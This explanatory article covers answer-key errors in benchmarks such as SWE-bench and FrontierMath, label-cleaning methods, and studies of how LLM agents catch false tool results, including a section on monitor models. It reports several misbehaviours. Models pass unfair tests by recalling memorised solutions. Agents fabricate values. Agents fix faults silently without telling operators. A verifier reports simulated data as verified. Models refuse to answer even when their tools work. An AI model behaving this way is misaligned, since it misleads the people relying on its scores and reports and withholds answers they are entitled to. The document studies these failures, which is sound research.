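How much harm labelling errors do depends on their pattern. Suppose labellers mark one in ten steam pictures as fire, at random. A model minimises its average loss by giving every steam picture a 10% probability of fire, so its best guess is still steam. Now suppose the error rate is the same, but the mislabelled tenth consists of every picture of steam from a kettle. A model that can recognise kettles will learn to label those pictures as fire with near certainty.

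In testing, every disagreement with the key counts as the model's error, so what developers report as accuracy is really agreement with the key.

### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two choices each, and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. Model A answers 95% of the questions correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. Model B answers 90% correctly where the key is right but repeats every error in the key.

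| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, key sound (900 questions) | 855 | 810 |
| Correct answers, key wrong (100 questions) | 95 | 0 |
| **True accuracy** | **95%** | **81%** |
| Points, key sound | 855 | 810 |
| Points, key wrong | 5 | 100 |
| **Score** | **86%** | **91%** |

Each question has only two choices, so Model A's five wrong answers on the miskeyed questions match the key and earn it five points. Model B still scores 5 points higher than Model A, although its true accuracy is 14 points lower.

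If the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, Model A scores 0.95 − 0.9e and Model B scores 0.9 + 0.1e. The scores are equal when e is 5%. Below that, the test still ranks the models correctly.

A perfect model would score only 90% on this test, so Model B must have repeated some of the key's mistakes to score 91%. A developer would need to know the key's error rate to recognize that score as a warning sign.

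### Ten widely used test sets

Researchers found errors of this kind in well-known data long before the latest audits. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten test sets of images, text and sound. A program first flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example or, for the two largest sets, each one in a random sample of those flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

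| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed / checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 / 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 / 275 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 / 5,440 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 / 2,500 | 10.12% |

The average error rate over all ten sets was 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag. But they define errors broadly. For 598 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, the workers reached no majority, and for another 597, most workers saw both the original label and the program's suggestion in the picture. For the remaining 1,721 photographs, or 3.4% of the set, most workers rejected the original label.

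Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did and the corrected labels less often, somewhat like Model B. When the researchers raised the share of mislabelled examples in the test, an increase of 6% was enough for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected ImageNet labels. Developers whose own data are noisier than these public sets therefore run the greatest risk of ranking models wrongly.

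The corrections can be wrong too. The workers saw the program's suggested label beside the original, which may have influenced them, and the researchers found cases where all five workers agreed on a mistaken correction.

### Three audits in 2026

A computer can check answers to programming and mathematics tests, but it checks them against something people wrote. In 2026, audits of three such benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) found error rates much higher than those for labelled photographs, but each rate had a different denominator.

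| Benchmark | Items examined closely | How they were selected | Faulty items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | A model often failed them | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | No selection | 147 | 42% |

#### SWE-bench Verified

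In SWE-bench, a model receives the description of a real software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests serve as the answer key. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 of these problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem, and the 500 kept after screening became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a model keeps failing are the most likely to have unfair tests. If the other 362 problems were all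 sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

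The audit also could not find tests so lax that o3 passed them every time with faulty fixes, because the 138 problems included none that o3 always passed.

Some models passed unfair tests because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One tested for a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the real software had added it in a later version. When OpenAI used another model to check for memorized material, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. A model that has memorized such material gains points in the same way as Model B, by matching the answer key in cases where a correct answer would not match it.

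OpenAI selected the problems, organised the review and published the result. The second team's check was part of the same project. OpenAI also builds models that compete on this benchmark, so it has an interest in how people explain those models' failures. But the audit contradicted OpenAI's own 2024 screening, in which three experts had passed every one of these problems.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed. One group, AI agents that could run the code with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 as broken. The other group, with five engineers reviewing each task, marked 249. Neither group examined the other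 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

The engineers had to form their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, but they could use it afterwards, so the two counts are not fully independent. The two counts differed most on lax tests, which the engineers gave as the most common fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

A model can pass a task that the engineers call broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right that 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have done so by satisfying a lax test, guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the solution, and the score alone does not show which.

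In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant reports auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure excludes tests that are too easy to pass, so it is compatible with OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

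#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians. Its estimates of the error rate changed a great deal as its methods changed:

| Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second expert review of a random sample | Errors in about 1 in 20 |
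| October 2025 | Estimate from the original release, rounded up for caution | 7%, taken as 10% |
| May 2026 | AI-assisted review of the benchmark | Fatal errors flagged in about a third |
| June 2026 | Published revision | Errors addressed in 42% |

The first result comes from Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*. The May figure comes from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, where Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before any new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the review corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The random 2024 sample should have represented the whole set, so the later rise in the error rate suggests that the second reviewers missed most of the errors, unless the later audit also counted smaller faults.

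The low estimate had affected a forecast. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI guessed that the models of that time would solve at most 70% of the problems in the three easier tiers, however often they tried. Of the 30% they would miss, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors and concluded that the other 20 were probably too hard. But the revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%, so faulty problems could account for all the expected misses.

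Errors in the key mostly lowered scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded that a faulty grading program had marked correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models as wrong. After the June revision, scores rose and the ranking stayed similar, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Epoch's newsletter. The summary lists GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier as about 35% before the revision and 72.5% after it, although the two figures come from different reports. The stable ranking makes sense because the answers are long numbers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to match a wrong key by chance, and the errors lowered every strong model's score.

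Few outsiders can check the revised key. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the original problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch may not share them without OpenAI's written permission. Only twelve problems are public. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also forces readers to rely on Epoch's reviewers for nearly all the corrections.

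### Confident learning

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors need a way to decide where to look. The program that flagged labels in the ten test sets used a method set out by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the existing labels and a model's predictions:

1. Divide the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
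2. For each class, average the probability the model gave to that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. If that class differs from the label, flag the example.

Suppose six pictures carry the label "fire" or "steam", and picture 3 really shows steam.

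| Picture | Label | Probability of fire | Probability of steam | Class that reaches its threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire | 0.95 | 0.05 | Fire | No |
| 2 | Fire | 0.85 | 0.15 | Fire | No |
| 3 | Fire | 0.15 | 0.85 | Steam | Yes |
| 4 | Steam | 0.10 | 0.90 | Steam | No |
| 5 | Steam | 0.25 | 0.75 | Steam | No |
| 6 | Steam | 0.55 | 0.45 | None | No |

The threshold for fire is the average of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15, which is 0.65. For steam it is 0.70. Picture 3 reaches the threshold for steam, so the method flags it. The model rates fire as slightly more probable for picture 6, but its probability of 0.55 is below the threshold, so the method does not flag the picture. A rule that compared each label with the most probable class would have flagged it. Separate thresholds also allow for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another.

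A flag is a reason to check a label before changing it. In CIFAR-10, the crowd workers upheld the original label in 221 of the 275 flagged cases and agreed on the suggested replacement in only 18, so automatic relabelling would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Labellers may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every leopard must be equally likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar. Labelling every kettle "fire" breaks this assumption. Suppose picture 3 shows a kettle. Holding it out of training does not help, because the model learns the mistake from the other kettles and might give picture 3 a 0.95 probability of fire. The threshold for fire rises to about 0.92, but picture 3 is still above it, so the prediction matches the label and the method flags nothing.

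The method can even flag the one correct label as an error. If most kettle pictures are wrongly labelled "fire", one careful labeller labels a kettle "steam", and the model gives that picture, too, a 0.95 probability of fire, the method flags the "steam" label. An auditor who trusted the flag would remove the only evidence in the data that the other kettle labels were wrong.

### The Dawid–Skene method

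When several people label the same examples, their disagreements provide information that a single label does not. A majority vote uses some of it but gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true labels together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority label as the first guess for each example.
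2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guesses to estimate how often that annotator is right.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true class, so it can represent an annotator who often labels steam as fire but never labels fire as steam. A simpler version with one accuracy per annotator shows how it works. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho label 500 pictures of fire and 500 of steam. Ana is right 90% of the time and the others 70%, and their errors are independent. On average, all three agree on 450 pictures, Ana alone disagrees on 130, Ben alone on 210, and Cho alone on another 210.

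In the first round, Ana agrees with the majority on 870 pictures and the others on 790 each, which gives first estimates of 87% and 79%. If Ana calls a picture steam and the others call it fire, the odds in favour of fire are

(0.79 / 0.21)² × (0.13 / 0.87) ≈ 2.1 to 1

so the method still sides with the majority. Later rounds lower the estimates for Ben and Cho, because they agree with each other on only 58% of the pictures, while each of them agrees with Ana on 66%. The final estimates match the true accuracies, and the odds become

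(0.7 / 0.3)² × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.6 to 1

The method now follows Ana when she stands alone. Its labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote.

The result changes if Ben and Cho make the same errors. Suppose they share a common-cause error from a faulty instruction sheet and always choose the same label. Each is still right 70% of the time.

| Annotator | True accuracy | Final estimate, independent errors | Final estimate, Ben and Cho share errors |
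|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Cho | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Ben and Cho now form the majority on every picture, so the first round gives them perfect scores, and later rounds have nothing to correct. The method estimates Ana's accuracy at 66%, which is how often she agrees with them. The final labels are right 70% of the time, but the method reports them as certain. Ana is the best annotator, yet anyone who used these estimates to choose staff would dismiss her.

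Auditors can expose the shared error by mixing in pictures whose content they know from an independent check. Ben should get about six out of 20 such pictures wrong, and a single mistake would disprove the estimate of 100%.

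## Tests of methods for detecting wrong observations

An agent at work seldom has known answers to check a tool against, unlike an auditor with pictures of known content. To find out whether a tool result is wrong, it has to compare the result with its own judgement, a second result from the same tool, a rule that correct data must satisfy, or a separate source. These checks differ mainly in how independent they are of the fault they should catch.

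### The model's own judgement

An agent can catch a false result without outside help if it can work out roughly what the answer should be. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested this on 31 mathematics problems with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents sent their calculations to tools, and in half of the runs a hidden program tried to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. For example, an agent asked for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5 instead of 16.

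The researchers compared four policies. Under the first, the agent submitted its answer without a check. Under mandatory reflection, the researchers prompted the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and answer before submitting again. Under the other two, the agent could use a verifier. One verifier was a fresh copy of the model that was given only the problem and the claimed result. The other was a different calculation, such as substituting a root back into its equation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

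| Policy | Haiku, true results | Haiku, one false result | Sonnet, true results | Sonnet, one false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 72.4 | 100 | 81.5 |
| Mandatory reflection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 96.7 | 79.3 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Optional different calculation | 96.6 | 79.3 | 100 | 84.6 |

The optional verifiers helped little because agents called them in only 26 of the 109 runs with a false result. Some agents checked in other ways, such as redoing the calculation. When agents checked in any way, 76 of 78 answers were right, compared with 12 of 31 when they did not check. This gap may overstate the value of checking, since agents may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see.

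Mandatory reflection would probably do worse in practice. The problems were easy to solve without a tool, and the agent that received 88/5 worked out the correct value, 16, itself. The hidden program also falsified at most one result per run, so a repeated call returned the true value. In 11 of the 55 reflection runs with a false result, the agent repeated the same call. If a lasting fault had returned the false value again and the agents had always accepted it, accuracy would have been 80%, barely above the 77% without any check. That is the worst case, because an agent that already knows the right value may reject the false one twice. With only 31 problems, the improvement for Sonnet could also be due to chance.

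A model's judgement is much less useful when the model has no way to work out the answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), agents had to count records in a catalogue of 400 invented entries. They used an API (an interface through which programs request data) that returned only the count. When the API silently mishandled a request, agents built on seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A prompt telling them to distrust tool results and check them for consistency lowered this only to 73.3%. Yang and colleagues' verification prompts also had modest effects.

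Asking a second model to judge the count didn't help either, because it received the same plausible number. Even when the harness (the program that runs the agent's tool calls) withheld every count the second model flagged as suspect, 70.8% of the answers were wrong.

Written reasoning gives an agent some protection against fabricating. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with faulty tools and counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the agents had to act without first writing down their reasoning. Telling them to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered it to 13.7%. But the instruction did not help when a tool returned incomplete or misleading data, which an agent may not notice. Fabrication was then 38% without the instruction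 and 40% with it.

### A second look by the same route

An agent can also call the same tool again. *When Tools Silently Lie* tests this with a benchmark called ToxicBench, in which a program alters a tool's result but leaves the underlying table unchanged. In one task, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer in the table is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. Because the amount is correct, it looks plausible, and the agent has to look at the rows again to find the error.

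ToxicBench measures three steps separately:

- An agent notices a problem if its final response points out a discrepancy or a possible error.
- It checks if, after the false result, it makes a fresh tool call that produces relevant evidence.
- It recovers if it has noticed or checked and then gives the correct answer.

Agents can check a false result and recover from it without reporting it. Two people labelled a sample of 200 runs, 77 of which contained a false result. Agents checked the result in 64 of those 77 runs and recovered in 60, but mentioned a problem in only one. Checking was so common because most of the runs had a second attempt built in. An operator who read only the final answers would almost never have learned that a tool was faulty.

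The main comparison of methods used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks:

| Method | Correct when the program altered results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, second answer used | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt checks the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Second attempt checks, with a checklist for both | 97% | 40 seconds |

A plain retry seems to beat deliberate verification. Part of that gap probably comes from the automatic scoring, because when people scored 20 tasks, the retry and the plain check both reached 100%. The retry's success has more to do with the experiment's design, in which the program altered only the first suitable result and didn't restart for the second attempt. The second attempt could get true data even if no one had asked the agent to verify anything.

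In ordinary use, faults can continue after the first call. If each call independently has a 5% chance of returning a false result, the second result is as likely to be false as the first, so replacing the first with the second gains nothing. The agent benefits only if it compares the two results, which would differ in up to 9.5% of cases. Comparing them doesn't help if the fault affects every call in the same way.

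In a smaller experiment, agents' accuracy depended heavily on whether the data they received at the second stage was true. The researchers asked them 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. With true data, agents that started afresh were right in 48 of 48 runs and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48, but neither group was ever right with false data.

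In other tests, the program could also alter later results. When it altered every suitable result, agents working on numerical tasks checked in at least 98% of the affected runs but recovered in only 59% to 72%, depending on the method. In 101 runs across all levels of alteration, agents checked but still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check also returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but a program could match an unaltered result to the correct answer in only one of them. So although checking failed in these runs, they don't show that agents often ignored good evidence.

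Dip and colleagues found the same pattern on ToolMaze, a benchmark that other researchers built. Sending every call twice and keeping the second result raised task success from 40% to 60% when the fault affected one call, but only from 26% to 27% when the fault persisted. The harness also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, a side effect that a test on read-only tables can't reveal.

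### Rules that correct data must satisfy

The thermometer program's fault hypothesis caught only implausible readings. A rule that checks whether several numbers fit together as they must can expose a false result even when each number looks plausible. Dip and colleagues propose SilentGuard, a method that builds such a rule into the harness.

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed. The harness then asks the same API for two more counts, the tumour samples that did not pass and all tumour samples. The first two counts must add up to the third:

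count with the condition + count without the condition = total

| API behaviour | Passed | Did not pass | All tumour samples | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 30 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the quality condition | 120 | 120 | 120 | No |
| Reports at most 5 records | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Adds 1 to every count | 91 | 31 | 121 | No |
| Counts "passed with warnings" as "passed" | 100 | 20 | 120 | Yes |

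The rule misses the error in the last row. The API wrongly returns 100, but it still puts every record on exactly one side, so the numbers add up. An API that returns false but consistent answers to all three questions passes for the same reason.

If the rule fails, the harness repeats the request once. If it fails again, the harness withholds the count and accepts only counts that have passed. After rejecting two unverified answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. The researchers compared this with leaving the decision to the agent. The table gives results for the seven open-weight models on faults the rule was designed to catch.

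| Response to a failed rule | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

SilentGuard lowered the rate of wrong answers in three versions of GPT-5.6 from 70.2% to 0.5%. When the researchers instead told the models to apply the rule themselves, the rate fell to about 4.5%. But accuracy with a working API also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer even when nothing was wrong.

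SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. For the open-weight models, correct answers during faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy with a working API stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of runs were faulty, agents without SilentGuard would answer 90% of the questions and get 24.6% of those wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of the questions and get 3.3% of those wrong.

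The method was less effective against six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after they had finalized its design. They ran the harness without a language model on 216 tasks. It reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but also reduced correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. The harness withheld 79 wrong counts and 43 correct ones. The 53 wrong counts it let through all came from faults that kept the numbers consistent. Some of the correct counts failed the rule because the API had mishandled one of the extra questions.

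A much simpler rule worked about as well as SilentGuard on real APIs. Dip and colleagues found that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored a misnamed condition and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The researchers then gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine such APIs. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. SilentGuard lowered this to 21.3%, and rejecting any condition whose name was missing from the API's published list lowered it to 21.0%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70%, because the rejection turned a silent error into an error message that the agent could act on.

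Checking the name doesn't reveal a bad value. In a test with dates in the wrong format, every answer was still wrong after this check. Another rule, which changed the date and flagged the result if the count stayed the same, lowered wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct. Rules also fail to flag a correct answer to the wrong question. When the researchers replayed 60 of the remaining wrong answers from real APIs, the counts in 38 fitted together because the agent had asked a different but consistent question.

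### Evidence that the tool returns

Many tool results can't be checked against a simple sum. For example, a tool that measures vehicles in a satellite image returns an area that could be almost any size. *RSure-Agent* describes a system in which the tool must also return evidence, such as the outlines of the objects it found, its settings and the number of usable pixels.

In one example, a tool reported a vehicle area of 506.6 square metres in an image. A program first checked that the result was complete and properly formed. A separate copy of the agent's model then compared the outlines with the image and found that they included a swimming pool. The system sent the result back, and a new measurement gave 34.2 square metres, which was within the accepted range.

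The verifying model also receives a score for how a given tool and setting performed on similar questions in past tasks. The score depends on whether the whole task ended in a correct answer, not on whether the individual result was right, so a good tool can get a lower score because of a mistake made elsewhere.

The researchers measured how often the agent used a wrong observation and gave a wrong final answer consistent with it. Both versions of the agent used GPT-5.

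| Benchmark | Errors that spread without verification | Errors that spread with verification | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5% | 69.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% | 26.4% | 31.4% |

Verification reduced the spread of errors, but most still reached the answer. The two rates for each benchmark come from different sets of tasks, because verification changed which tools the agent used and where errors occurred. Accuracy rose much less than the spread of errors fell, partly because agents often failed for other reasons. In 520 tasks, a result failed verification, the system asked for more evidence, and it later accepted a result. Only 47% of those tasks ended in a correct answer.

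The overhead on EarthBench was small, with model calls up 18%, text processed up 19% and average time up 4%. The researchers also adapted two existing methods to the same agent. CRITIC, which checks an answer after the agent writes it, reached 66.9% accuracy but processed 38% more text than RSure-Agent. A checklist for judging tool results reached 65.3% and processed 16% more.

The paper doesn't report how often the verifier rejected correct results. At least one result failed verification in 72% of the EarthBench tasks, whereas in the researchers' earlier analysis of a different agent, only about a fifth of all the tasks contained a wrong tool result. Some of the failures must have involved missing evidence or badly formed requests, but the gap suggests that false alarms may also have been common.

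### A second model that monitors the agent

Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the four agents. In an early version, they simply asked the monitor whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so a veto was weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

The researchers therefore moved most of the final check into code. The code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, counts and averages from the rows the agent received. If the answer contains no value to check, the code prompts the agent to restate the result. After these steps, the second model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked. A veto gives the agent one chance to revise its answer, so a false alarm does not necessarily eliminate a correct one.

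With the monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, compared with 2,100 runs on the same set of tasks without it. The results were uneven, with Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricating 6.9 percentage points less often but also answering correctly 5.7 points less often. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to each run, in which the agent took about 11 steps.

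These checks compare the answer with the tool outputs, so they can't show that the outputs are wrong. Suppose a tool returns only half of a sales table. The agent adds up those rows and reports revenue of $32,000, although the full table adds up to $48,750. The checking code repeats the sum, gets $32,000 and reports no error. For this group of faults, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 monitored runs, the monitor never intervened, because it began supervising an agent only after an error had appeared.

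### A separate source

None of these five studies tests the strongest kind of check, a comparison with a source that has different underlying data. *When Tools Silently Lie* notes that a check can avoid copying the false result and make a fresh tool call, but still read the same table. All 133 tasks in the original benchmark had this limitation. SilentGuard likewise sends its extra questions to the same API, and the other systems use either the same model or the same tool outputs.

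Suppose two sources each return a wrong number 2% of the time, their errors are independent, and wrong numbers almost never match. The sources would disagree in about 4% of cases, and the first would be wrong in about half of those. Comparing them would reveal nearly every error in the first source, but it would miss cases where a common cause gave both the same wrong number.

### False alarms

Most of a good detector's flags can be false when errors are rare, as with the fire alarm. Suppose 2% of an agent's inputs are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 180 of the 200 wrong ones and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are right.

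The table shows how the share of correct flags depends on how common errors are. Experiments hide this effect because researchers have to make faults common to measure detection. The last column uses rates from the SilentGuard study, where a judge that could see the three counts flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without.

| Inputs that are wrong | Flags that are right, 90% and 5% detector | Flags that are right, SilentGuard study's judge |
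|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 86% |
| 25% | 86% | 66% |
| 10% | 67% | 40% |
| 2% | 27% | 11% |

False alarms are harder to avoid in a long task. The detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct results has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm when an agent reads 20 of them. If 2% of inputs are wrong, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1.8% of correct inputs for at least half of its flags to be right.

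A second detector can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent, and the system acts only when both detectors flag an input. Of the 670 inputs the first detector flagged, the second flags about 162 wrong ones and 25 correct ones, so 87% of the double flags are right. However, the system now catches 81% of the errors instead of 90%. If the second detector always agrees with the first, only 27% of the double flags are right, the same as with one detector.

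Dip and colleagues base the response to a broken rule on the rule's expected false-alarm rate. SilentGuard withholds a result only if it breaks a rule that should never fail on correct data, or a learned rule with an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%. If the result breaks any other rule, the harness only warns the agent. The estimated rate for a learned rule that has held on n correct examples is 1/(n + 2), so a rule needs at least 98 examples to meet the 1% limit.

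Even a rule that looks certain depends on assumptions. If five of 120 tumour samples have no recorded quality result, the API may correctly count 90 that passed and 25 that did not, and the rule then rejects a correct answer. The rule raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from real APIs, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The mandatory reflection policy wrongly flagged a correct result in one of 31 runs for each model (3.2%), and the true rate for either model could be as high as 17%. Neither test is large enough to show whether most flags would be right when faults are rare.

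### How the methods compare

The studies measured different outcomes, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. The table lists each method's gains in its own test, its drawbacks, and what it had in common with the original fault.

| Method and study | Effect on errors | Cost | Shared with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reflection, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | Accuracy with one false result rose from 77% to 100% | A second pass, with 3.2% false distrust | The same tools |
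| Plain retry, *When Tools Silently Lie* | Accuracy rose from 89% to 100% when the fault did not repeat | About twice the time | The same tool and table |
| Consistency rule, Dip and colleagues | Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% on expected faults and from 61.1% to 24.5% on new ones | Up to six extra requests per count, and correct answers withheld | The same API |
| Evidence from the tool, *RSure-Agent* | Spread of errors fell from 93–97% to 70–76% | 19% more text processed | The same tool and image |
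| Monitor with code checks, Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% | 6.4 extra model calls per run | The same tool outputs |

The retry and the reflection policy had the highest success rates, but they were tested on the easiest faults, because a second call could return correct data. The consistency rule was tested on faults that repeated on every call, and it still stopped most of the wrong answers it was designed to catch. It needs no extra model call, so it is a good choice where correct data must obey a known rule. Few such rules exist for images or text. Evidence from the tool can be used more widely, including in those cases, but it is much less effective.

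All five studies are preprints reporting tests that their own authors ran. Some parts depend less on the authors than others. *When Tools Silently Lie* had two people label runs without seeing the program's scores, and they agreed with the program on 96% of the final answers. *RSure-Agent* used benchmarks from other groups, although its authors adapted the competing methods themselves. Dip and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the planned experiments, and 26 of 39 held. Company policy prevents them from releasing the records of their main GPT-5.6 tests.

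SilentGuard's result on ToolMaze is the best available indication of how it performs outside its authors' own benchmark. No exact rule applied there, so the harness could only repeat a suspicious call and warn the agent. With SilentGuard, agents completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults. They completed 32.7% with the best combination of published methods and 43.7% when the harness sent every call twice.

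## Removing a false belief and deciding whether to act

A detector's flag does not change what the system believes. By the time anyone notices a wrong observation, the system may have built a plan on it, copied it into a summary or sent it to another agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced how errors persisted in 95 failed runs of systems with several language-model agents. They took 88 from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and seven from a second collection.

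For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. It then filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, whether anything in the record contradicted it before the failure, whether anyone flagged a problem, and whether the response removed the false state (the wrong belief, plan or message). Every entry about a step had to cite a place in the record so readers can check it.

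| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| The record held evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 of 68 |
| An agent received the evidence but never mentioned it | 41 of 68 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 of 68 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| The agents responded, for example with a retry or a new plan | 34 of 95 |
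| The response removed part of the false state | 4 of 34 |
| The response removed all of it | 0 of 34 |

In 88% of the runs with contrary evidence, an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

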